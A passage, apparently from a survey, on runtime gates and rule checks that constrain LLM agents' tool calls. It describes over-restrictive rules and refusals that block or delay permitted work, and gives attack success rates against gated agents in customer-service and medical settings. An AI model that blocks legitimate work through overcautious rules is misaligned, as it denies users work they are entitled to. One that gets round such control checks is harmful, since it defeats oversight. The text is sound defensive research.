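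Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, examined errors in such translations. In one case, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. EF authenticated is then false because the user can never be authenticated, much as a component stuck in Off can never reach another state. Simple checks against the list of tools repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

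These checks cannot find a rule that works as written but forbids the wrong thing, so Yu and colleagues also replayed their rules over recorded conversations. They found one that blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in successful runs. With the corrected rules, the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

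### How much useful work the limits prevent

Limits can stop an agent from doing its job. Mondl and colleagues warn that if rules are too narrow, developers may switch the protection off altogether. Measurements of this cost vary widely:

| Test | Tasks completed without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only permissions | 53.1% | 12.5% |
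| Yu and colleagues, banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The large loss in the second row came from the permissions the researchers chose. These permissions let the agents read records but not change anything, and many tasks required changes. On telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, the agents' success rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

Other systems reduce task completion less. With *Sapien* (2026), which generates a policy for each task, agents completed 43 of 80 runs on one set of tasks, compared with 45 without it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues report that fixed checks maintained or improved task completion on three benchmarks. One explanation is that an agent can see from a refusal what was wrong and try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

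*Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives a more pessimistic account based on *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, a small language model checked its own proposed actions in a separate step, and in one setting it intercepted 94% of the forbidden ones. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

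These results are weak evidence that enforcement destroys useful work. Without any checking, the same agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks within the rules, so there was little useful work to destroy. The models had only 9 and 20 billion weights, and most violations in the retail tasks involved identifiers they had made up. The checker could also make mistakes, and after three rejections in a row the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating.

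Checking takes time as well, but few researchers have measured how much. Only one of the six enforcement systems that the survey compares has a reported time, which is milliseconds per rule. Yu and colleagues report microseconds per decision for their fixed rules, but their reconstruction of a checker based on a language model made runs 74% longer. Refusals cause further delay because the agent has to plan again. In a simulation described in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the filter refused 4.6 calls per ordinary run but only 2.4 per run containing an attack, so the refusals mostly delayed harmless work.

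Designers can reduce the loss by offering an alternative. Agent-C, a system in the survey, generates a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small correction and proves that the policy allows it. When an agent that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget proposes to spend 70 more, the program can suggest 40 instead, if the task allows a smaller amount. The program found a correction for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on their success is unknown.

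Stronger models may also lose less when their permissions are restricted. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict permissions on tasks that could be solved within them. The success rate was 57.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 79.3% for the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the gate's own facts are wrong

A gate's environment model covers the database, the tools and the people involved, and it can be wrong, just as a car's estimate of its brakes can. The guarantee of Sankar and colleagues assumes that the software reports the database accurately and that every consequential call passes through the gate. It does not cover the step that turns a customer's free-form reply into a record of consent. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note that if an attacker has altered the company's address directory, their monitor will follow its rule correctly and approve the wrong address.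 The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that the designers forgot to write.

Some facts are uncertain even when nothing has failed. Suppose an agent may send a document only if two classifiers find no private data in it, and each misses 2% of private documents. Both would miss 0.04% of private documents if their errors were independent, but 2% if they missed the same ones. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calculates bounds that hold however the errors are related, and notes that methods assuming independence can severely underestimate the risk. Engineers still have to measure each classifier's miss rate under realistic conditions.

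### Harm that no single action shows

An agent can cause harm without making a tool call, for example by giving dangerous medical advice or misleading a customer about a contract. In the attack tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it. Some medical attacks, such as manipulating a diagnosis, succeeded in 21% to 37% of runs with the gate.

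Harm can also build up over several permitted actions. For example, a limit on each payment does not limit the total, but a gate that keeps a running total can enforce a budget. This works when someone can describe the harmful sequence using facts the gate records. Deception is harder because whether a sentence deceives depends on what is true, what the listener already knows and what the speaker is trying to achieve, and the gate records none of these.

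Hong and colleagues estimated how much of this problem remains in practice. In three benchmarks with explicit rules, they judged that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to tools. The agents had narrow jobs, such as airline bookings. In a wider review of 80 benchmarks, 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. One included an instruction not to fulfil "anything unsafe" but didn't define "unsafe".

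Designers can move some statements into the part of the system they can check. For example, a medical assistant might be allowed to state a dose only by calling a tool that inserts it from an approved table. A gate can then check that the dose matches the patient's recorded age and weight, but not whether the assistant was right to recommend the drug.
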